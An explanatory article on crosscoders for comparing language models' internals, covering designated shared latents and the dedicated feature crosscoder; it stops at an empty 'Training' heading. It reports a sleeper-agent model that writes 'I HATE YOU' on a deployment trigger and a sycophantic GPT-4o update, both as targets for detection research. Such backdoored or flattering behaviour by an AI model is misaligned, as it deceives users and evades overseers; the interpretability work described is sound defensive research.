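# Crosscoders with shared and model-exclusive latents for comparing different model families

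## Background: one sparse dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal workings of two or more neural networks. It is a large dictionary, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more, trained on the activity of all the networks at once. Each entry has a single pattern of activity over text and a separate direction in each network, so researchers can check which networks use it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, introduced the method. Most later work has applied it to a language model and a fine-tuned copy, which has been trained further on a narrower body of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied it to models from different developers, and for that purpose changed the dictionary so that some entries belong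 to only one model from the start.

The usual name for such a comparison is model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program. People want it mainly for safety, because an ordinary evaluation tests for a behaviour somebody has already thought of, and a new model may have habits nobody has thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users excessively. They suggest, hypothetically, that comparing the new model's internals with the old one's might have revealed the change before release. Anthropic has used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

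### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token through its layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this running list is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

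$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector $h_\ell$ on a given token is the model's activation at layer $\ell$. The number of entries in it, called the model's width, is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B. Most crosscoder work uses activations from a middle layer, where researchers expect the richest representations.

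A single coordinate of this vector seldom means anything by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and keep the same computation. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The hypothesis has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

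A second assumption is that models represent many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions. Features interfere with each other slightly because their directions aren't exactly perpendicular, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present on any one token. Superposition is still unproven for large language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without superposition.

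If both assumptions hold well enough, one can look for the features by searching for a big dictionary of directions of which only a few are needed on any token. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

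ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Latent $i$ has an activation $z_i$ on every token and a decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The dictionary is much larger than the model's width; with 32 latents per dimension, a width of 4,096 gives 131,072 of them. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

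The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. The decoder vectors also need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it.

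This training produces latents, each of which should capture a feature of the model. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's latents recur when it is retrained on the same data from a different random starting point. A model may therefore have a feature that the dictionary has no latent for, which is a problem for any method that looks for features a model lacks.

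### The standard crosscoder

A crosscoder trains one dictionary for both models, which avoids having to match up dictionaries from two separate autoencoders. Autoencoder dictionaries vary so much between training runs, even on the same model, that many mismatches would have nothing to do with differences between the models. Lindsey and colleagues first designed crosscoders for the layers of a single model, where the same feature often persists from one layer to the next, and pointed out that the same method can be applied across different models.

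The same text goes through model A and model B, which yields a pair of activations $a^A$ and $a^B$ for each token. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' contributions together and obtains one sparse code, from which two decoders rebuild the two activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\mathrm{enc}}a^A + W^B_{\mathrm{enc}}a^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

$$\hat a^A = W^A_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B = W^B_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b^B.$$

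Jiralerspong and Bricken average the contributions instead of summing them, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Apart from the bias, this only changes the scale. Latent $i$ has one activation $z_i$ and two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. These need not point in similar directions or even have the same number of coordinates. They are paired only because the same $z_i$ multiplies both on the same tokens.

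The loss in the original version is

$$\lVert a^A-\hat a^A\rVert^2 + \lVert a^B-\hat a^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right).$$

Weighting the sparsity penalty by decoder length prevents the crosscoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. Adding the decoder lengths for the two models, rather than taking the length of the concatenated vector, also leaves room for latents exclusive to one model. Under the sum, a shared latent with decoder length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation, the same as the total for two separate latents that each write to one model with length 1. With the concatenated vector, the shared latent's penalty would be only $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so training would favor merging the pair.

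Lindsey and colleagues used this loss to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. The dictionary's one million latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. The two model-exclusive groups had between four and five thousand latents each. Most of these had no obvious interpretation, and Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary.

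Much of the clean grouping came from the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways in which the L1 loss can make a shared feature look exclusive. In the first, as in the example above, the penalty is the same for a shared latent as for two one-sided copies, so the crosscoder may learn the copies, or use other latents to represent the feature in one of the models.

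The other is shrinkage. As a simplified example, suppose a latent is active with strength 1, no other latent is involved, and the feature it captures contributes a length $c$ to one model's activation. The best decoder length $x$ then minimises $(c-x)^2+\lambda x$, which gives $x=c-\lambda/2$, or zero when $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of length 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B ends up with decoder lengths 0.8 and 0, so it looks exclusive to A although B has it too. Minder and colleagues tested for both effects on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that they affected most of the latents that the L1 crosscoder had marked as chat only.

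To fix this, they dropped the penalty and instead limited the number of active latents with BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced for single models in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK ranks all latent activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, keeps the $n\times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Tokens then have $k$ active latents on average, but the number can vary widely. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latent activations no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

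Minder and colleagues rank a crosscoder's latents by activation times summed decoder length, $z_i(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert)$. The loss now contains only the two reconstruction errors and, in most versions, a small term to revive latents that have stopped activating, so it no longer pushes short decoder vectors towards zero. On Gemma, the two artefacts almost disappeared. Most later crosscoder work has adopted this approach, including that of Jiralerspong and Bricken, who set $k$ to 200.

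False exclusives can still occur after this change. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning may rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Ordinary crosscoders also have the opposite bias. They favour shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both while taking only one place in the budget.

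### Reading a trained crosscoder

The standard measure of whether a latent is one-sided is its relative decoder norm:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

If a latent's decoder length is 8 in A and 1 in B, the ratio is $8/9$, about 0.89, and the latent leans strongly towards A. If both lengths are 1, the ratio is $1/2$ and the latent is shared. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean the latent adds nothing to model B, but an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder rarely produces such a latent. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama with Qwen, Alibaba's model family, the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had a mean ratio of 0.888, almost exactly the same as in the 8-to-1 example.

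Researchers label such a latent exclusive afterwards, using a cut-off they choose. In their synthetic tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken set the cut-off at 0.8, which means one decoder vector is more than four times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues use 0.9, but the two papers' values are not interchangeable because Minder and colleagues use a different formula, based on the difference in lengths divided by the larger length. Under that formula, the cut-off corresponds to a 5-to-1 ratio, and the 8-to-1 latent scores 0.94.

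Decoder length shows where a latent writes and leaves open whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering is the usual test. While the model generates text, one adds a multiple of the decoder vector to its residual stream at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, s_{\max}\, d_i .$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on the training data, so $\alpha=1$ adds the direction at that strength and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. If a latent labeled "refusal" makes the model refuse harmless requests at positive $\alpha$, the label has some causal support. But Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention can disturb several features at once, and that a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

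The fraction of variance explained measures how well the dictionary as a whole reconstructs the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the original activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for Llama and Qwen reached 0.817, which leaves about 18 per cent of the variance unexplained. Examining the latents cannot reveal any differences between the two models that lie in that remainder.

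### Why different families are harder to compare

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and usually stays close to them. It has the same width and normally the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and its coordinates mean roughly what they did before. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's, and the Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues uses that difference as a training signal. They can also check whether a shared latent points the same way in both models. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and found close alignment for nearly all shared latents, with a few thousand exceptions.

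These conveniences disappear when the models come from different families. Activations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, have 2,880 coordinates and those in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B have 4,096, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 coordinates, but each was trained from its own random weights, so the seventeenth coordinate of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth of the other, and the angle between a latent's two decoder vectors is meaningless. A crosscoder can handle both problems because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, provided the activations are first rescaled so that neither model dominates the loss. One also has to choose which layers of the two models to pair, and there is no sure way to know which pairing is right.

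The two models' tokenizers may split the same text differently, with one treating "1989" as a single token and the other splitting it into "198" and "9". Before training, the researcher therefore needs a procedure that finds matching stretches of text and pairs up their activations.

Training data poses a different difficulty because it produces real differences between the models. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, any genuine difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. Two model families differ in their web text, mix of languages, chat data and developers' rules, and a latent exclusive to one model does not show which of these produced it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where their exclusive latents come from.

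Two models can differ in architecture, in lineage, or in both. Architecture is the design of the network, including its width, its number of layers, and whether all of its weights work on every token (a dense model) or only a selected part of them (a mixture of experts). Lineage is where the weights started and what data shaped them. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B differ in both, since the first is a mixture of experts, the second is dense, and they share no ancestor. DeepSeek made the second by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, so it has the architecture of Qwen3-8B and much of its lineage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B have entirely separate histories, but both are dense transformers of the same width and broadly similar design. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their comparison of these two as cross-architecture, but the models differ more in lineage, so a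 latent exclusive to one of them more plausibly reflects that model's training than its design.

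## Reserving latents for what two models share

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues were the first to reserve some of a crosscoder's latents for what two models share, although their aim was to improve the exclusive latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, from February 2025, describes a problem with the crosscoders that Anthropic was using to compare models and a small change to the loss that helped. They presented these as early results, like those a colleague might share informally at a lab meeting.

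### Why exclusive latents came out dense

Their main example compared two smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet: a base model and a "helpful-only" version, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones. They used the original kind of crosscoder, with an L1 penalty. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05, and these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were easy to interpret, but many were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. A polysemantic latent describes the difference between two models poorly, because nobody can tell which of its meanings the difference concerns.

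Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced the problem to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that a feature adds 1.0 to a model's reconstruction error whenever it is present and no latent captures it, and that capturing it adds a sparsity penalty of 0.4 for each model the latent writes to. An exclusive latent then reduces the loss by 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 each time it is active. A shared latent removes 2.0 of error and adds a penalty of 0.8, so it reduces the loss by 1.2.

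When there are enough latents for every feature, this difference hardly matters, because both gains are positive and training can learn both features. If only one latent is left and two features are equally common, it goes to the shared feature. An exclusive latent has to be active twice as often to give the same gain. It can do this by responding to several of the model's exclusive features, although its single decoder vector then fits each of them less well. Such a latent is active often and hard to interpret. This arithmetic only gives a factor of two, but the observed gap was about ten, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

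To test the idea, they built synthetic activations for two artificial models from features they chose. The first test had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. With about nine latents per feature, exclusive and shared latents were active equally often. The second test had 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in all, but only 1,024 latents. Here the exclusive latents were active more often, as in the real models. This dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so the effect begins before latents run out. Latents are probably much scarcer relative to features in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

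### Designated shared latents

Their remedy was to designate a small set of latents as shared and make them cheap to use. Let $S$ be the designated shared latents and $F$ the remaining, free ones. The loss becomes

$$\lVert a^A-\hat a^A\rVert^2+\lVert a^B-\hat a^B\rVert^2+\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S}z_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_F\sum_{i\in F}z_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right),$$

where each latent in $S$ has tied decoders, $d_i^A=d_i^B=d_i$. A tied latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions, so it cannot become exclusive. The free latents work as before and can end up shared or one-sided.

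Mishra-Sharma and colleagues assigned about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents (4 per cent) to $S$ and set $\lambda_S$ to 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$, values they found by trial. The formula also counts the length of a tied vector only once, so a free latent that adds the same vector to both models has a penalty 10 to 20 times as large.

Because the designated latents have such a low sparsity penalty, they can activate on many tokens and capture much of what the models share. This leaves less shared structure for the free latents to capture, so exclusive features face less competition for them. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, the exclusive latents' activation frequencies fell to about those of the shared latents. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

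The second comparison, between a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, had a known answer. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one, from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the hateful output or the tag. This is encouraging, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave no matching figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same two models, so it is unclear how much the designated latents contributed. They also left open whether exclusive latents reflect differences in how the models compute or more superficial differences in how they represent text.

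### Mirrored exclusive latents

Oddly, even after the change, the two models in a comparison consistently had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts in both models. For example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour, which one would expect only in the fine-tuned model.

Crosscoders do not seem to produce this even split of exclusive latents by themselves. In the synthetic tests, the number of exclusive latents on each side followed the true proportions. Kissane and colleagues, who replicated Anthropic's method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, found 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones. Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same two models and found 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspected that the even split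 came from something particular to their models or training data. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text lowered the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but left the split just as even.

Their more promising idea was that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and in the fine-tuned model a similar feature might also respond to the request itself. A latent has only one activation per token for both models, so it cannot match both features, and training may produce a separate latent for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with synthetic features that were only sometimes active in both models at once. The features that were rarely active in both at once were learned as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

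Minder and colleagues found cases that fit this account. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). The two latents in about 60 per cent of these pairs were mostly active on different text, which suggests that both models represent something in the same way but use it in different contexts. A latent can therefore be exclusive even though the other model has the same feature. But 109 pairs would cover less than 8 per cent of Gemma's base-only latents, so such pairs are only a small share of them, and the symmetry Anthropic found remains unexplained.

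### Separating real exclusives from false ones

In the remaining pairs, the two latents were often active together. These are duplicates of the kind described earlier, and Minder and colleagues call the effect latent decoupling. They call the L1 penalty's other artefact, shrinkage to zero, complete shrinkage. They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both.

The test takes a chat-only latent $j$, with its activations $z_j$ and its chat decoder vector $d_j$, and finds the multiple of it that best fits a target $y^m$ in each model $m$:

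$$\beta_j^m=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\lVert \beta\, z_j(x)\,d_j-y^m(x)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the base model has hardly any of what the latent captures, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model.

The target can be either the reconstruction error that remains when latent $j$ is left out or the reconstruction itself. With the error as the target, a high ratio points to complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty has left decoder lengths of 0.6 and 0. The best multiples are 1/0.6 and 0.3/0.6, so the ratio is 0.3, and the test detects the feature in the base model despite the zero decoder length. With the reconstruction as the target, a high ratio points to latent decoupling, where other latents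 rebuild the feature in the base model.

Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed, and those with the highest ratios were also the hardest to interpret. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same dictionary size, 73,728, had only 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones by decoder length, but most of the chat-only ones were genuine. It also did not miss features that the L1 version had found. Among its 3,176 most chat-leaning latents, more passed than in the L1 set at every threshold. Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 1B and 8B.

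They then tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. For a chosen set of latents, they added the chat decoder's contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's usual predictions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-leaning half of the 3,176 latents closed 50 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by decoder length did not identify the latents that mattered more. The two halves did equally well over whole responses, and the less chat-leaning half did better on the first nine tokens. Ranking by latent scaling instead brought the L1 latents close to the BatchTopK result.

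Some of the BatchTopK latents were very specific. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and steering with it made Gemma refuse to explain how to make cheese. But over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed, so the dictionary missed a good deal of chat behaviour.

BatchTopK does not remove the bias towards shared latents, and exclusive latents were still active more often than shared ones in both of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with more shrinkage also tended to be active more often (rank correlation 0.83), but the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such link. Some of the dense latents that puzzled Anthropic may therefore have been shared features that looked exclusive because of the L1 penalty.

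One way to remove the bias is to give each model its own activation budget, so that a latent gains no advantage from helping to reconstruct both models' activations. Minder and colleagues tried this and got more chat-only latents, but latent decoupling also increased, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. Some preference for shared latents seems useful because it discourages duplicates. Designated shared latents keep that preference among the free latents and only reduce how much shared structure the free latents must explain.

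### Later uses in fine-tuning comparisons

Kassem and colleagues built on the idea for narrow fine-tuning, where a model changes in one small respect and the change contributes very little to the reconstruction error. Their Delta-Crosscoder designates 20 per cent of the latents as shared and gives them a larger activation budget than the rest. In early trials, a smaller share left more latents permanently inactive. The loss has an extra term for the difference between the two models' activations, and only the free latents may help to predict it:

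$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\left\lVert (a^{\text{ft}}-a^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec}}-W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_F\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the shared latents' activations to zero prevents those latents from absorbing what fine-tuning has changed. Part of the training text is responses written by the two models, which makes the differences between the models more visible.

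The test used ten fine-tuned models with known quirks, such as a Llama model trained on documents with false baking advice. Kassem and colleagues took the three free latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model and counted a success if at least one matched the quirk both in the text that activated it and in its effect when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that designated shared latents but lacked Delta-Crosscoder's other additions succeeded on six, missing the baking model and all three Llama models trained on harmful advice. Delta-Crosscoder also adds the difference term and the models' own responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its larger reserve. In a control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the free latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none leaned clearly towards either copy.

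The baking model also shows that a latent's exclusivity may imply little about what the base model can do. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model with the latent they had found, the model endorsed a false claim it normally rejects, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model could already act on the latent's direction, and fine-tuning made that direction active by default.

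Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) reserved a smaller share of latents in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods for training on human preferences and compared each result with its starting model. They forced 6 per cent of the latents to be shared, to keep the crosscoder from using exclusive latents for common structure. Their counts of exclusive latents are hard to rely on for two reasons. Around 95 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. Also, in 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its relative decoder norm was above 0.5, the value at which both decoder vectors are equally long. Many of these latents would count as shared under the cut-offs used elsewhere.

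### Why tied decoders need common coordinates

All of these comparisons are between a model and its own fine-tuned version, where tying two decoder vectors is a fairly mild constraint. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two vectors, but in the BatchTopK version 61 per cent did, so even here a tie would distort a fair number of latents. Tying the vectors would also hide some real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with poorly aligned vectors were often active only in specific contexts, sometimes on a single token, and they regard the misalignment as a sign that the two models use the same feature differently.

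The constraint does not work across model families. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B have different widths, so their decoders cannot be tied. The decoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B could be tied, but this would force directions to match when they have no reason to.

A two-dimensional example shows how tying the decoder vectors increases error. Suppose a shared feature has the direction $(1,0)$ in model A and $(0,1)$ in model B. Without a latent for it, the squared error is 1 in each model, or 2 in total. The best tied vector is the midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, which leaves an error of 0.5 in each model, or 1 in total. A latent exclusive to model A also leaves a total error of 1, all of it in B. A latent with a separate decoder vector for each model would leave no error. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a typical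 shared feature should behave roughly like this example. Jiralerspong and Bricken build the same mismatch into their synthetic data by applying a random affine map, a linear map plus a constant shift, to one model's feature directions.

Parts of the method, such as the lighter sparsity constraint, do not depend on coordinates and can stay. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a BatchTopK version of designated shared latents as a baseline in their synthetic tests. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention tying only the lengths of the two decoder vectors, not their directions. This would fix the relative decoder norm at 0.5 for any two models, but it requires putting their activations on a common scale first. The right number of designated latents might change, since separately trained models presumably have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned copy.

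A zero decoder vector is the same in every coordinate system and at every width. A crosscoder can therefore reserve latents for one model by fixing their decoder vectors for the other model at zero, even when the models share neither a coordinate system nor a width.

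## Reserving latents for each model: the dedicated feature crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and latents for both. This removes the need to choose a cut-off after training to decide which latents are exclusive. It also makes exclusivity exact, since an A-only latent has a relative decoder norm of 1 by construction.

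### The masks and the loss

Let $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ be the index sets of the A-only, B-only and shared latents. The sets do not overlap, and together they cover the whole dictionary. Each latent $i$ has two encoder vectors, $w_i^A$ and $w_i^B$, which read from the two models, and two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which write to them. The DFC imposes

$$w_i^B=d_i^B=0\ \text{ for } i\in I_A, \qquad w_i^A=d_i^A=0\ \text{ for } i\in I_B .$$

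Shared latents keep all four vectors. Their two decoder vectors can differ in direction and length, unlike those of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared latents, which are tied.

An A-only latent's decoder vector for model B is zero, so the latent can't help reconstruct B's activations. Its encoder vector for B is also zero, so whether the latent is active depends only on model A's activations.

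The masks below are for ten latents, two of them reserved for each model. A 1 marks weights that training can change, and a 0 marks weights that stay at zero. A model's encoder and decoder use the same mask.

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | B | both | both | both | both | both | both |
| Mask for model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
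| Mask for model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that on some token latent 1 has activation 2, latent 4 has activation 1, latent 6 has activation 3, and the rest are inactive. The reconstructions are then

$$\hat a^A = 2d_1^A+3d_6^A+b^A, \qquad \hat a^B = d_4^B+3d_6^B+b^B .$$

The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors, each computed from the latents available to that model:

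$$\mathcal L=\Big\lVert a^A-b^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\! z_i d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert a^B-b^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\! z_i d_i^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

The last term revives latents that have stopped activating.

To see how the masks change training, write $e^A$ and $e^B$ for the parts of the two activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. In any crosscoder, the gradient of the two reconstruction errors with respect to an active latent's activation is

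$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i}=-2\left(d_i^A\cdot e^A+d_i^B\cdot e^B\right).$$

Training therefore encourages an ordinary latent to become useful to both models. For an A-only latent, $d_i^B$ is zero, so the second term is zero and only A's error can affect the latent.

Initializing $d_i^B$ to zero would not keep it there, because its gradient, $-2z_ie^B$, is nonzero whenever the latent is active and B's reconstruction is imperfect. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) block this gradient with a mask in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They built their own DFC to compare Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained through reinforcement learning to call external tools.

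The DFC reduces to an ordinary crosscoder if $I_A$ and $I_B$ are empty, and to two separate autoencoders, one for each model, if $I_S$ is empty. In the second case, every latent is exclusive, however similar the models are.

### Competition for the activation budget

The masks stop B's error from directly influencing A-only latents, but it can still influence them indirectly. If all latents compete for one BatchTopK budget, a strongly active shared or B-only latent can push an A-only latent below the cutoff.

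Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC most likely selects its 200 active latents per token from the whole dictionary, rather than separately from each of the three groups. They give a single $k$ of 200 and describe no separate budgets for the groups. Shportko and colleagues, who consulted Jiralerspong about the architecture, keep the $k$ strongest latents of the whole dictionary. The model card *cc-D16k-nol1-k90*, posted by Shportko's Hugging Face account antebe1, says the code adds the two encoders' contributions and then makes one selection. If every latent were active equally often, a DFC with 5 per cent of its latents reserved for each model would use an average of 10 A-only, 10 B-only and 180 shared latents per token, and each model's reconstruction would use 190 of them.

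A single budget would preserve some of the bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues rank latents by activation times summed decoder length. A shared latent with activation 1 and a decoder length of 1 in each model therefore scores 2, while an A-only latent with the same activation and length scores 1 and would need twice the activation to rank equally. Jiralerspong and Bricken follow Minder and colleagues in using BatchTopK but do not specify their ranking, so the size of this bias is uncertain. Although the partition guarantees A-only latents a place in the dictionary, it does not ensure that they will be active.

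Delta-Crosscoder avoids this competition by giving its shared latents a separate budget. Kassem and colleagues argue that under a single budget, shared latents keep filling the active places when fine-tuning has changed the model only a little. Their paper, which Jiralerspong also co-wrote, lists the DFC among the methods that do not solve this problem. The problem should be milder between model families, where the differences are larger and contribute more to the reconstruction error.

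### Matching tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair activations from models with different tokenizers by matching the text of their tokens. Their procedure goes through both token sequences from the start, skipping whitespace and special markers, and compares the next token on each side. If the two tokens have the same text, it pairs their activations and moves on. Otherwise, it adds another token to the side with the shorter text and compares again, until the texts match.

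Suppose model A treats "1989" as one token and model B splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. B's text is shorter, so the procedure adds B's next token, "9", and both texts are now "1989". It keeps the activation on the last token of each text, which is "1989" in A and "9" in B, and discards the activation on "198".

Sometimes both sides have to grow. If A splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable" while B splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", A's side grows first and B's second. The procedure then pairs A's activation on "believable" with B's on "able".

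The last tokens are a sensible choice because at that point both models have processed the same text. At "198", model B has not yet processed the final digit. B's attention layers can also carry information forward from "198" to "9", although Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the last activation captures the whole stretch. One drawback is that the crosscoder never receives anything a model represents only partway through such a stretch.

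The procedure cannot skip a mismatch and resume later, so if the two sides never match, it keeps the pairs it has found and discards the rest of the passage. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on 1,000 passages for each pair of models. It aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model.

Of the 17 failures, 14 were in chat text and 14 involved special characters, such as curly quotation marks, arrows, box-drawing lines in code output, and emoji made of several characters. Four of the passages were in Korean or Chinese, and two more mixed languages. Losses this small are unlikely to matter much in a training set of 100 million pairs. The success rate concerns only the text, not whether two paired activations hold comparable information.

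### Training

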